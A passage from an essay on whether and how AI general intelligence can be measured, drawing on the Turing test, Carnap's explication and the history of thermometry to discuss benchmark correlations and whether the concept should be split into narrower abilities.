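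Speed of learning on a single task is easy to measure once somebody decides whether to count minutes or attempts, but judging a whole system is no easier than before. Goldfeder and colleagues object that OpenAI's definition would require an ever-growing set of tasks, but checking that a system can adapt to "any task humans can do" would require one too. They also leave "utility" undefined, so two judges could disagree about which tasks beyond human ability count.

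### Replacing a question with a test

In 1950, Alan Turing replaced the vague question of whether machines can think with a test of whether a machine could pass for a person in a typed conversation. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) defends this approach by arguing that nobody understood human intelligence well enough to define it, so people would have to judge machines by what they could do.

The substitution produced a question that an experiment could answer, and Johnson reports that GPT-4.5 fooled its judges most of the time. But many people did not accept that this answered the original question. *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that participants at the London anniversary meeting agreed to retire the test because people are too easily fooled into thinking a system is intelligent. A substitute can settle a dispute only if both sides accept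 it before they know the result and still think afterwards that it tested the right thing.

In Carnap's account of explication, a substitute must also resemble the old concept and be fruitful in research. Aguilera Briones treats his five criteria as a version of these requirements and adds that whoever redesigns the concept should be independent of the verdict.

### The thermometer analogy

Researchers also don't have to perfect a concept before they start measuring, as the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang shows in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). To check that mercury expands evenly as it warms, early scientists needed to know the true temperature, which they couldn't know without a reliable thermometer.

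Scientists started from the sensation of hot and cold, which was good enough to show that the liquid in a tube generally rises as things get hotter. They then looked for fixed points. Even the temperature of boiling water varied with the vessel, so they learned to use the steam above it. In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type with one another. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely, so he could choose air without knowing the true temperature. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature using the theory of heat engines, and physicists used his definition to correct the air thermometer. At each stage, scientists used a crude standard to build a better one, then used the better one to correct the first.

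To copy Regnault's method, two teams could use the same specification to build tests of learning that share no tasks. If the specification is good, a system should get about the same score on both. Tests of human intelligence do well on a similar check. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, cites research in which the general factors from independently constructed sets of tests correlated at more than 0.95.

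The evidence for AI is weaker. Krakauer found that all 28 pairs among eight benchmarks were positively correlated, with an average of 0.82, but newer models tend to be better at everything, which is enough to produce such correlations. On a set of four benchmarks, one factor accounted for 92 percent of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 percent among four models from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer takes this as a sign that models are becoming more specialised. With only four models, though, even unrelated scores would give about 60 percent on average, so the later figure is very weak evidence.

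Thermometers could also be checked against physical laws. A temperature reading helps to predict the pressure of a gas and the greatest possible efficiency of an engine. The equivalent for intelligence would be a stable relation between test scores and something else, such as how much supervision a system needs in a new job. Human scores predict performance at work and in education, but nobody has yet established such a relation for AI scores on the ten faculties of Burnell and colleagues. Hernández-Orallo's calculated difficulty is a small step towards a law, though the results depend on the choice of reference model.

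Testing AI is harder than measuring temperature, partly because developers train models for known benchmarks, whereas publishing a thermometer's design doesn't change the temperature at which water boils. AI tests therefore need fresh tasks.

There is also a physical reason that temperature is a single quantity. If two objects are each in thermal equilibrium with a third, they are in equilibrium with each other, so one number for each object is enough to determine which way heat will flow between any two. There is no similar law for ranking minds. If one model is better at mathematics and another is better at remembering last week's work, which is more intelligent overall depends on how much weight each ability is given.

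Better measurement might therefore split general intelligence into several concepts. In the eighteenth century, Joseph Black distinguished temperature from quantity of heat, which explains why a warm bath can melt more ice than a cup of boiling water. Researchers may similarly end up measuring sample efficiency, retention and transfer to new environments separately, and keep "general intelligence" as a loose everyday term, like "warmth".

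This makes Vallor's comparison with phlogiston partly testable. If independently built tests give similar results for systems whose developers couldn't prepare for them, and the common score predicts success at unfamiliar work better than separate scores do, keeping general intelligence as a concept in the science of AI will be justified. If the results increasingly diverge as systems become more varied, her case for dropping the concept will be much stronger. In either case, an employer or a regulator would still have to decide which abilities matter for a particular job or licence.
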